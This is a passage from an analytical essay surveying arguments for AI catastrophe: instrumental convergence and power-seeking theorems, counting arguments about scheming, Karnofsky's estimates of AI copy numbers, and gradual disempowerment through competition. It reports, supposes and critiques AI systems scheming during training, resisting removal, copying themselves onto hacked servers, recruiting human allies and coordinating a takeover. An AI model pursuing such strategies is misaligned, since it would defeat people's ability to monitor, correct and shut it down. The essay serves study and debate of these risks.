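Philosophers also dispute individual items on the list, especially the preservation of goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. Once an agent abandons a goal, it no longer has that goal, so it isn't failing to pursue a goal it has. But Gallow finds that agents with random desires would often keep them. He considers an agent that can either keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make it choose the first prize. It keeps its desires more than half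 the time, because it may turn out to prefer the second prize. These two conclusions are compatible. Changing goals might break no rule of rationality, and most agents might still avoid it because they decide using their current goals.

*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, by the philosopher Nate Sharadin, raises a more basic problem. Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Sharadin considers two existing accounts, one based on probability and one based on fit, and argues that neither works.

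### A worked example

A small calculation shows why so many researchers still find the idea compelling. Suppose an agent has two actions. The first shuts it down for good, which is one end state. The second keeps it running and lets it choose later among three others. We know nothing about the agent's goals, so we draw a reward for each of the four end states independently from the same continuous distribution. The agent knows these rewards, cares only about which end state it reaches, and always chooses the action that leads to the highest reward available.

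Each of the four states has a 1/4 probability of having the highest reward. Shutting down is best only if the shutdown state has the highest reward, so the second action is best with probability 3/4. If the second action keeps *n* states open instead of three, the probability is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 90% for nine states and 99% for ninety-nine. Although nobody gave this agent a goal of surviving, it usually stays on because most of the goals it might have require it to.

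Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a far more general result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They worked with Markov decision processes, mathematical models in which an agent moves among a set of states and collects a reward in each. The agent's current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Turner and colleagues take any reward function, whose rewards need not be independent, and consider every way of shuffling those rewards among the states.

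In the example above, suppose shutdown is worth 10 and the three open states are worth 3, 2 and 1. This agent would shut down. But there are 24 ways to assign those four values to the four states, and only six of them give the 10 to shutdown. In the other 18, which is 3/4 again, the agent would stay on. The theorem is roughly that if one set of end states contains a copy of another set, at least as many arrangements of the values favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. This version applies to agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. Another version covers agents that care more about the near future, but it requires the environment to have a stricter kind of symmetry.

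Turner and colleagues also define power, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

V\* is the most reward the agent can get starting from state *s*. R(*s*) is the reward for already being there, which the formula subtracts because the agent can't affect it. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to later rewards, and E is an average over all the goals it might have. If rewards are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3.

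This definition doesn't guarantee the result. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which the action that gives more power is best only a third of the time, because for most goals it is a detour. But they expect the result to hold in many familiar settings. If someone kept Pac-Man's maze and ghosts but replaced its scoring with arbitrary rules, it would still be best under most of those rules not to die immediately.

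The theorem assumes an agent that acts perfectly and sees the whole state of its environment. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks hide information and that trained systems are rarely optimal. They write that they haven't proved that superintelligent AI would seek power, but they conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They don't yet know when seeking power means taking it from someone else.

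### From staying on to taking over

Resisting shutdown is far less extreme than seizing the world. Thorstad argues that the theorem suggests people couldn't easily switch off an agent that already wanted to disempower humanity, but gives little reason to think an agent would want this in the first place. Power in Turner's sense is just a good position from which to achieve one's goals, and an agent could want that for a goal such as saving the whales.

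Gallow asks what we can infer about an agent's choices if we know nothing about its desires. If the desires are drawn at random, each action in a one-off choice between two is equally likely to be the better one. When there are several choices in a row, agents are more likely to choose actions that leave them more choices later, as in the worked example. They are also more likely to choose actions with more predictable results and, in many cases, to keep their desires. He finds no general tendency to pursue survival, resources or technology.

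An agent could favour having more choices without favouring survival. Gallow imagines one that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it gets the same choice again. An agent with random desires will probably play the first round, because many more of its possible plans begin that way. Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to pick a number up to a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they hardly ever choose either.

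Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea of convergence. He measures an agent's power by the range of gambles open to it, where a gamble is a set of outcomes with their probabilities. A dead agent has only one gamble. A living agent could usually get the same one by doing nothing, and it also has others, so survival brings at least as much power as death. The same reasoning applies to free information, which an agent can always ignore. I. J. Good proved a closely related theorem in the 1960s. If one position improves on another in every direction, any agent that isn't indifferent to everything will choose it, and will accept at least some small risk to get it.

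Real choices are rarely this simple. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and can either rule out one, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise the probability of one to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the rest should take the first option, while an agent that loves one outcome and dislikes the rest should take the second. Nobody can say which option gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants, and Tarsney proves that no general ranking could settle every case like this.

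But Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent could do better by its own standards than to have it, so even near-absolute power would tempt most agents, unless they were already content or the attempt would require too great a sacrifice. If AI agents live among many strong rivals, as powerful people do today, he thinks the usefulness of power may be little help in predicting how they will behave. This suggests that the danger from instrumental convergence depends less on how intelligent an agent is than on how far ahead of everyone else it is.

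### Whether training picks goals at random

These results apply to real agents only if real goals resemble a random draw. *Counting arguments in AI safety* describes the general pattern of reasoning, which is that if there are many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. In this case, only a tiny fraction of possible goals are compatible with human survival.

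One problem is that the answer depends on what we count. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If the worked example had nine dream states and three open ones, the agent would put itself to sleep with probability 3/4. Perhaps developers could then make AI safe just by adding enough dream states, but that is hard to believe. More plausibly, a sensible agent would regard the dream states as much the same, but then the number of states was never what mattered. A defender could reply that the futures open to a running agent differ in ways that matter for most goals, whereas dream states don't. This seems right, but it relies on a judgement about what agents care about, which counting was supposed to make unnecessary.

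Thorstad also objects that the shuffled agents aren't the ones people will build. There are many more ways to harm an old lady at a crossing than to help her, so most shuffles of his own values would have him rob, blackmail or murder her. But that doesn't mean he came close to having such values.

In 2024 the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a similar point about training. They were responding to Carlsmith's work on scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. A schemer could have almost any final goal, whereas a well-behaved system without ulterior motives needs roughly the right one, so there seem to be many more possible schemers than well-behaved systems. Belrose and Pope replied that this counting argument would also show that neural networks can't work. Of all the networks that fit a set of training examples, the great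 majority would give wrong answers to new ones. Yet trained networks usually do well on new examples, because training strongly favours some solutions over others. Alexander Turner, the lead author of the power-seeking theorem, now also rejects the best-known counting arguments about deceptive AI.

Carlsmith distinguishes a strict version of the argument, which treats every goal that fits the training as equally likely, from a hazier one. The hazier version is that because so many goals would lead to scheming, we should take the possibility seriously until we learn more about what training favours. Other defenders point out that networks do well on new examples partly because researchers spent years developing methods to achieve this, and that nobody has yet found equally reliable methods for shaping their goals. Researchers can also detect a network that answers badly by testing it on new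 examples, but a schemer would try to pass the test.

Belrose and Pope are right that counting can't give us a probability of catastrophe. Their example shows that training favours some solutions over others, but not that it favours the goals we want. Someone who drops the counting argument still needs evidence about which goals training favours.

### Which step carries the weight

The goals of AI agents will almost certainly differ at least slightly from ours, but this alone is nearly harmless. Thorstad's example is a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. He argues that a system would be catastrophic only if it cared far too little about human disempowerment, or cared so much about something else that this outweighed its concern about disempowerment.

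Russell argues that a system optimising hard for only some of the things people care about will often push the others to extremes whenever that helps even a little. A goal that differs from ours only by leaving out one important thing could therefore still have terrible results. The danger also depends on how hard the agent optimises. An agent that stops at "good enough" could have quite a few flaws in its goals without doing much harm.

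The step from a large difference in goals to conflict is fairly strong, but it depends on circumstances. Tarsney points out that power isn't always a contest. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would give way to any of the others, each has absolute power over the toppings. Power becomes a contest when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that even then, AI systems might not want power badly enough to seek human extinction. A state that seeks power doesn't necessarily destroy all its rivals, since it may care at least modestly about their people. But this is reassuring only if AI systems care at least modestly about us, which assumes that their goals aren't too different from ours.

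The argument therefore depends mostly on its second step. If AI agents gave people's welfare and freedom roughly the importance that decent humans do, they could be strange in many other ways without much danger. If they gave people's welfare and freedom no importance and could gain near-absolute power, conflict would be hard to avoid. Nobody can work out which kind of agent training will produce from the number of possible goals or from one case of evolution. Gallow therefore calls for less speculation and more careful empirical work on what future AI systems are likely to want, if they want anything. Tarsney also leaves the question open, but remarks that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

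## The argument from numbers and speed

Tarsney's question concerns a single superintelligent agent, but a company that has trained one capable agent can run thousands or millions of copies of it. The argument from numbers and speed is that this could make AI agents dangerous even if none is much cleverer than a clever human.

It takes about 25 years to raise and educate a doctor, and the next doctor takes just as long. But a trained model's weights fit on an ordinary hard drive and cost almost nothing to copy. The main expense is the computing power needed to run the copies.

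The AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein points out in *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk* that people can also share a model's skills by copying its weights, whereas nobody can learn French by copying the connections in a French speaker's brain. This works only for skills stored in the weights. What a copy learns while working normally stays in its notes until the developer trains the model again.

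Copies also work through nights and weekends, so each can put in 168 hours a week, as much as four full-time employees. They may also think faster than people. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in a passage quoted in *Counting AGIs* that by about 2027 the hardware used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about very rapid AI progress, describes a leading company using 6% of its computing power to run a million superintelligent copies by the end of 2027. Each would think at 50 times human speed and get through a 40-hour week of thinking in 48 minutes.

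Speed can be dangerous by itself when a system goes wrong faster than people can react. In 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost about $440 million in 45 minutes while staff were still looking for the fault.

### Karnofsky's arithmetic

The best-known version of the argument is *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, which Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, published on his blog Cold Takes in 2022. He asks whether AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone if they attacked, and leaves aside whether they would want to. He thinks superintelligent systems could do this easily, but that systems with roughly human abilities could also do it if there were enough of them.

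Karnofsky imagines a system that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. He then estimates how many copies the developer could run for a year on the computing power that trained it:

copies = training compute ÷ (compute per second for one copy × seconds in a year)

He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that each copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the computation used for training could run 10³⁰ ÷ (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷), or about 300 million, copies for a year.

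That is more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, but only about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies would not outnumber people at first, but Karnofsky expects them to catch up by earning money to rent more hardware and by finding ways to run more copies on the same hardware.

Karnofsky's inputs come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need, partly by comparison with the brain. He assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computing power in her central estimate, and that training uses ten times her central estimate of what would be available in 2036. Both choices raise the number of copies, and her central figures for 2036 would give only about 3 million. Karnofsky says that her full set of central assumptions would give more copies than his, because they imply a much bigger training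 run at a later date. In his formula, the more computing power a system takes to train, the more copies its developer can run afterwards.

Training compute is only a proxy for a company's hardware, so it is better to count the hardware directly. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) estimates that OpenAI could perform about 10²⁵ operations a day for running models. That is enough for 1.2 million copies using Karnofsky's figure for the compute each copy needs, or a little over 100,000 if each needs 10¹⁵ operations per second, a common estimate for the human brain.

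Epoch AI prefers to compare AI with human workers by counting tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. It puts GPT-5's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day. People think at around 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so OpenAI's hardware would be equivalent to 80 million workers. However, GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million. Combining the two methods gives 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that GPT-5 could do.

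The same figures suggest that Karnofsky overestimated the computing power needed to run each copy. Running GPT-5 at human thinking speed would take 20 to 120 times less than he assumed. But GPT-5 can't do everything that a remote worker can, and a system capable of that might need more computing power.

### How many agents there are

Companies have published few figures for how many agents they run. Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on its most-used internal platform. That is far fewer than 7 million, but it excludes the agents that Anthropic's customers run.

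Usage figures are easier to find but harder to interpret. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* gives figures for OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. In August 2026, agents there used 7.3 trillion tokens, compared with 1.4 trillion for people. But more than 85% of the agents' tokens were text they had already processed and were rereading. Without the rereading, the agents' total would be at most 1.1 trillion.

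The number of agents that could exist is growing quickly. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses forecasts of memory-chip shipments to estimate how many agents the chips made from 2025 to 2027 could run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives a range of 33 to 171 million agents at once for the most capable models. Running nonstop, they would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. A cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, could run as about 1.9 billion agents on the same chips.

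These are totals for the whole world. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of global AI computing power in 2025. If they kept that share and used all of it for agents, they could run roughly 7 to 50 million of the most capable ones. Li and Bye also warn that construction of the data centres could be delayed, and that there may not be enough demand for so many agents.

An agent is also not the same as a worker. No model has yet met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, so Karnofsky's population of human-level remote workers doesn't exist. But existing hardware could run such a population soon after someone trained its first member.

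### What numbers add to the danger

Large numbers of AIs would add labour. Epoch AI puts the combined staff of the leading AI companies at around 10,000, so even one million competent digital researchers would outnumber them a hundred to one. If these researchers worked on AI, they could improve their successors or find ways to run more copies.

But a hundred times as many researchers wouldn't necessarily make progress a hundred times as fast. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) compares research with ordinary production. A firm that doubles its workers, machines and land can produce at least twice as much by doing everything twice, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work discovers nothing extra, because the second copy of an idea is mostly worthless. Some steps also have to wait for others.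 If such steps make up a tenth of a project, even unlimited workers can't finish it more than ten times as fast.

Faster thinking partly answers this objection because it shortens the steps that have to happen in order, but it doesn't help when the next step is waiting for cells to grow or a factory to open.

Numbers would also help with persuasion. A politician can't have a long private conversation with every voter, but a large population of copies could. Sohl-Dickstein expects future systems to tailor text, audio and video to each person, using a record of what that person has responded to online. Agents that needed human help could approach millions of people and would only have to convince a few.

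Third, more copies mean more chances for something to go wrong, so a failure rate that sounds negligible for one agent can make a failure somewhere almost certain in a large population. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-million chance, *p*, of a dangerous failure each year. If copies fail independently, the chance that at least one of *n* copies fails in a given year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This is about 3% for 30,000 copies, 63% for a million and 99.9% for 7 million.

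However, copies of one model don't fail independently. They have the same weights, so a situation that makes one behave badly will often do the same to the others. Suppose the weights have a 1% chance of containing a flaw that gives each copy a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during the year, and that without the flaw no copy ever fails. Each copy's overall chance of failure is still one in a million. But the chance of at least one failure among a million copies is now 1% instead of 63%, and if the weights do contain the flaw, about a hundred copies will fail. With independent failures, a hundred in one year would be practically impossible.

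So the formula can greatly overestimate how often something goes wrong and greatly underestimate how much goes wrong at once. Which error is worse depends on how much damage one copy could do. If a single rogue agent could cause a catastrophe, a population with shared flaws would be safer than one with the same number of independent flaws. If people could handle a few rogue agents but not a hundred thousand, shared flaws would be the bigger worry.

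Ordinary software has already failed in this way. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that failures could likewise become correlated if essential institutions relied on the same models.

One advantage of shared weights is that a developer who finds a flaw in one copy has found it in all of them and can fix them together. Copies don't always behave identically, though, because they have different instructions and histories. When OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, many joined in but others didn't.

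### Chips, power and physical work

Chips can't be copied as easily as software. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, discusses logic chips, memory and power. He expects the main constraint by 2030 to be ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. He doesn't expect power to be a problem in the United States. Memory is already scarce. According to Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025.

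Growth in computing power may slow as projects get bigger. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's computing power adds a year to the time needed to build it. On that assumption, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030.

These limits have not stopped growth so far. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the capacity to run agents has recently grown even faster, by 4.6 times in a year. The Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) adds that Epoch AI expects slower growth from here, partly because the latest generation of Nvidia chips brought an unusually large improvement. The 4.6 figure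 is calculated, and in a test with one model, Kimi K3, the newest chips achieved only about half the predicted throughput.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader objection in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He argues that people who expect self-improving AI to quickly become vastly more intelligent than humans rely on growth assumptions they haven't adequately supported. A summary of his paper mentions obstacles such as rising energy use, the soaring price of chip factories and transistors that are already only ten atoms across. This is a good objection to a sudden leap to superintelligence, but a weaker one to Karnofsky's argument, which needs only human-level systems and a lot of hardware, much of which companies are building anyway.

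Physical bottlenecks also make AI systems dependent on people. Humans mine the metals, run the power stations, operate the chip factories and replace broken parts in the data centres. If an AI system killed everyone tomorrow, it would probably stop working before long. A system that could plan would therefore have a reason to keep people alive and working, or to wait until robots could replace them. This dependence makes an early attack unlikely, but it lasts only as long as people do the work.

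### Whether AI agents could overpower humanity

Karnofsky agrees that being able to unplug the machines would help people, but in Cold Takes he describes how a large population of agents might get around it. In his scenario, the agents behave well for years while companies give them more work and perhaps control of robots and weapons. Some recruit human allies with money, threats or promises of good treatment later, and the allies rent servers and buy property in their own names. Others exploit security holes to use a company's servers for something else while the servers seem to be doing their normal work. Once the agents have a safe base, they earn money, develop weapons and infiltrate other computers until they can win openly.

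He compares this to a revolution. Rebels mostly avoid hopeless isolated attacks, then rise up together when they see a chance of success, so warning signs may come too late for the government to respond. He also doubts that keeping the number of agents small would be enough. As long as computing power is for sale, a single agent could hack into servers, make copies of itself and use the money the copies earned to rent more servers.

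The rebels would have trouble getting and hiding enough hardware for a secret base. Li and Bye estimate 33 to 171 million agents. Running that many would take all the AI memory shipped worldwide in three years, and large data centres are hard to hide. With 1% of that hardware, the rebels could run between 330,000 and 1.7 million of the most capable agents. That would match the size of a large army, but the agents would need people or robots for everything physical. Better chips and more efficient models would make hiding easier.

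Karnofsky also assumes that AI systems all over the world coordinate against humanity, including the ones people rely on for help. He states this assumption openly, so that he can consider whether AI systems could win separately from whether they would try. But his population figures therefore support his conclusion only if AI systems would side with each other.

History suggests that numbers are a poor guide to who ends up in control. Around 1900, about a thousand British civil servants and some 70,000 British soldiers governed nearly 300 million Indians. They could do it because Indians filled most of the posts in the army, the police and the government offices, and British rule became unworkable when enough Indians withdrew their support. Today's AI systems would likewise need a great many human allies, but systems that already ran most of an economy might not.

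Subduing people who refuse to cooperate can also be very hard. The United States had far better weapons than the Taliban but left Afghanistan after twenty years without defeating them. But American voters got tired of the war, and AI systems might not tire of one or care about civilian casualties.

Killing everyone would be harder still. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, and the survivors carried on. Sienicki and Sienicki treat extinction as a separate claim for this reason. People live in many places and circumstances, and some could adapt even after a worldwide disaster. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why efforts to intervene, survive and adapt would all fail.

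The argument's central claim is that AI could cause a catastrophe without being conscious, hating anyone or intending harm. It describes a gap between what AI systems can do and people's ability to monitor, limit and interrupt them. A widening gap doesn't prove that control has failed, since existing safeguards may still leave a comfortable margin. The argument gives no probability of extinction, and it requires separate evidence for each step from a first failure to a permanent loss.

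People are spread across the world, which is a strong reason to doubt that AI would kill everyone but a weak reason to think that people would stay in charge. By Sienicki and Sienicki's definitions, humanity could be permanently disempowered while people went on living, even in comfort.

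## How competition could displace humans without any attack

People could lose control of their future even if no AI system disobeyed anyone. In this version of the argument, AI systems do their owners' work well, and anyone who keeps giving that work to humans falls behind.

In 2023 Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper started the blog Planned Obsolescence. Cotra wrote in *What we're doing here* that they wanted to think ahead to a future in which AI makes all the most important decisions, which she called the obsolescence regime. In this future, anyone who wants something done would rather ask an AI system than a person, because the AI system is cheaper, faster and perhaps smarter. A company that let only humans make its decisions would lose customers to companies with AI managers, and a country with human generals would lose wars to countries with AI generals.

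Companies might gradually hand over decisions to AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, imagines a company that uses an AI system to produce its advertising. At first, staff check everything. After the system goes months without a mistake, the checks look like a waste of money. The company finds that asking for a new campaign works better than describing one in detail, and eventually gives the system a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Each step saves money, so a rival that refuses has higher costs.

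In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra asks how much an industry's output would fall if everyone in it stopped working. In every major industry, the answer has always been 100%. Combine harvesters multiply what a farmer can grow, but without any farmers they would sit in the fields and we would starve. She uses "adequacy" for the point when machines can first keep an industry going by themselves, however badly. At "parity", removing the machines would do more damage than removing the people. At "supremacy", removing the people would increase output. Chess has already reached supremacy. A human with a computer can draw against a computer alone only by accepting every move the computer suggests.

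Companies face the strongest pressure to remove people altogether at supremacy, because until then a company with no humans would do worse than one that kept some. Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. The mines, power stations and chip factories behind AI would reach these stages later, once robots could run them. These are her best guesses, and each date depends on the one before.

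### Natural selection among AI agents

Competition could also change what AI agents are like. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks argues that natural selection can occur without genes, as long as three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin hold: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others.

AI agents seem to meet all three conditions for natural selection. Companies, armies and private users want different things, so they will adapt their agents in different ways. New agents will resemble old ones because developers copy code, reuse training data and imitate successful rivals. Customers will buy more of the agents that work best. Selection could also act quickly because its effects depend on how many generations pass, and AI generations are much shorter than human ones.

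Hendrycks worries that competition would spread selfish traits among AI agents. He calls a trait selfish if it helps an agent's design spread at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends anything. Suppose some companies tell their agents never to break the law, while others tell theirs only not to get caught. The second group of agents has more options, so it will sometimes make money where law-abiding agents can't. Similarly, an office can easily get rid of an agent that nobody depends on, but not one that handles its payroll, contracts and email. Agents that are hard to remove would therefore become more common, even if nobody designed them to protect themselves.

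He thinks competition has already made AI less safe. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, followed explicit rules that its programmers could inspect. Modern systems can do far more but are much harder to inspect, and developers accepted this loss of transparency because the new methods worked better. It doesn't follow that they would also give up obedience, since customers notice a disobedient product much sooner than an opaque one.

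A small calculation shows how little advantage a trait needs. Suppose 1% of agents are of a less restrained variety, and their number grows 10% faster per period than the number of restrained agents. At the start there is one unrestrained agent for every 99 restrained ones, and each period multiplies that ratio by 1.1. The unrestrained share after *t* periods is therefore

share = 1.1ᵗ ÷ (1.1ᵗ + 99)

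The share reaches half when 1.1ᵗ = 99, which is after about 48 periods, or four years if a period is a month. The share grows by only a tenth of a percentage point in the first month, which people could easily miss, but by more than two points a month around the halfway mark. After 72 months it is 91%. With a 1% advantage instead of 10%, reaching half would take 462 months, or more than 38 years.

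The calculation assumes that the advantage never changes and that nobody intervenes.

### Who does the selecting

The obvious objection is that customers, companies and regulators decide which AI agents spread, and they can prefer obedient ones. Natural selection would still operate, but it could favour restraint. If fines and lost customers turned the 10% advantage into a 5% disadvantage, the less restrained variety would shrink from 1% of agents to less than 0.1% over the same 48 periods.

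One of Hendrycks's own examples supports this objection. He describes web browsers as evolving, and points out that Internet Explorer died out even though Microsoft had made it hard to avoid. People stopped using it because it was slow and insecure. Users chose which browsers survived, and they mostly got better ones.

But people can select only for what they notice. Volkswagen sold cars with software that cut pollution only when it detected an emissions test, so regulators approved cars that passed the test, thinking they were clean. People also choose things that aren't good for them, which is why TikTok's rivals copied its addictive short videos.

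*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude for signs that the chat might distort users' view of reality, replace their values or lead them to act against those values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for these effects. A company that trained its models to earn high ratings could therefore make the problem worse without meaning to.

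Regulators can correct for some of this, as they eventually did with Volkswagen, but a country with strict rules may lose business or a war to one without them. Hendrycks and colleagues think the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe is a failure to coordinate and stop AI races. The selection argument is therefore strongest where restraint puts a competitor at a serious disadvantage, people can't easily check for it, and no single authority covers all the competitors. Military AI meets these conditions better than customer service does.

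### The economy, culture and the state

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the economy, culture and the state serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because none of the three can function without people. If AI systems took over the work, all three could function without people, and voting and buying might not be enough to keep them serving human interests. The argument doesn't rely on agents becoming selfish.

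Companies need workers, so they pay wages. Workers spend those wages on food, homes and holidays, so companies produce them. If AI systems did nearly all the work, most people would have little to sell, though comparative advantage might still leave them with jobs, perhaps badly paid ones. Companies could then make more money by supplying one another and the owners of AI than by supplying everyone else.

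Andrew Critch and David Krueger listed economic displacement among the risks in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020). They worried that people who no longer contributed much to production would lose the bargaining power they need to protect themselves, for example from pollution. Critch later imagined a "production web" of automated companies that mine, manufacture and ship goods mainly for each other. The companies work too fast for any human to follow, and they gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinkable water and farmland.

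Kulveit and colleagues discuss a related possibility that Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz raised in 2018. If AI systems multiplied quickly and competed with people for land and energy, basic necessities could become too expensive for humans, who might also be too weak to defend their property.

People currently write most songs, sermons and political arguments, and other people decide whether to pass them on. This limits how far ideas that ruin their followers can spread. The Shakers, an American religious sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the 1840s and have only a handful now. If AI systems produced most culture and decided what to recommend, harmful ideas could keep spreading without healthy human followers. This part of the argument is the hardest to test because people already disagree about which cultural changes are harmful.

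A state needs people to pay its taxes and carry out its orders. The August 1991 coup attempt by hardliners in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons could allow that kind of disobedience. It also predicts that military leaders will replace human operators because AI will be faster and may be cheaper, and because turning down a superior weapon looks irresponsible.

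*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a state funded by AI with one funded by oil. A government that gets its money from oil doesn't need its citizens to be productive, so it has less reason to look after them. The paper claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is badly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Citizens of those two countries are fairly comfortable but have very little say in how they are governed, which is arguably a better warning.

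Norway is the standard counterexample. It discovered large oil fields in 1969 and is still one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because it had strong institutions before it had oil. This supports the paper's advice to tax AI use early, while governments still depend on their citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues are especially pessimistic because the three systems affect each other. People usually use one to correct another. For instance, voters get the state to restrain companies, and newspapers embarrass politicians. But AI companies that earn most of the money can pay for lobbying and much of the media, and a government that gets most of its revenue from those companies will hesitate to restrain them. Governments also compete with each other. Kulveit and colleagues quote MacInnes and colleagues, who write that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether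 or not it is good for people".

Taking work back from AI systems could become harder each year. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares AI to the power grid, which nobody can shut off without enormous disruption. People would also have less reason to learn skills that AI systems already had, so fewer people might be able to do the work themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues call this enfeeblement.

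*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds that accounts of gradual disempowerment share the assumption that AI will keep progressing without interruption. The criticism is fair, because a lasting pause at the present level would leave people essential to every industry. A temporary pause would only postpone the problem and give people more time to prepare.

### Ownership and law

Many critics reply that people will still own the companies and make the laws. Pensioners in rich countries do no paid work, but they live fairly well and have a lot of political influence because they have savings and votes. Perhaps everyone could retire in the same way.

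One problem is that most people own very little. *Intelligence Curse* predicts that automation will move up through companies from the most junior jobs to the most senior. By the end, capital and control over AI would matter far more than people, and someone born without either would have almost no way to rise. This would be a disaster for most of humanity, but it wouldn't put machines in charge, since some people would still own them.

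Owners might lose control too. The AI researcher Beren Millidge points out that landed aristocrats owned most of the wealth at the start of the Industrial Revolution, yet industrialists still overtook them. Cotra has compared humanity to an eight-year-old who inherits an enormous fortune, according to 80,000 Hours' introduction to an interview with her. The child legally owns everything but has to hire adults to manage it and can't tell which of them are any good. Real heirs of that age usually keep their money because courts and honest trustees, who are also adults, protect it. If the courts and trustees relied on AI as well, humanity would have no comparable protection.

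So ownership protects people only as long as someone enforces it. Laws that people pass while still economically essential could help, as Norway's institutions did, though a future government could repeal those laws.

### Whether loyal AI would help

The history of software seems reassuring, because people have depended on programs without being disempowered by them. Airlines rely on autopilots and banks on programs whose work no employee could do by hand, but airlines still decide where to fly and banks still decide whom to lend to. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge.

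This record is good evidence about the next few years but, as Cotra's thresholds show, much weaker evidence about a world past parity. All of it comes from a world in which every major industry would stop without people, so software owners have never had to keep control of something that could manage without them.

Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that human disempowerment is the baseline outcome even if developers solve alignment to the user and developer. People would still voluntarily give AI systems more and more power, because each person who did so would gain by it. AI systems loyal to their users could explain a 2,000-page law to a voter, warn a shareholder about a bad deal, or lobby for people who can't afford a lobbyist. But a loyal adviser might warn a company that things will end badly if every company delegates to AI, and still correctly advise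 it to delegate, because refusing alone would only bankrupt it.

This is a weakness in the hope that alignment solves everything, but Mowshowitz goes too far if he assumes that people can't cooperate. Countries agreed to stop making the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, even though each could have saved money by cheating. Loyal AI systems might make such agreements easier to negotiate and monitor, but they would need to do so before reversing course became too difficult.

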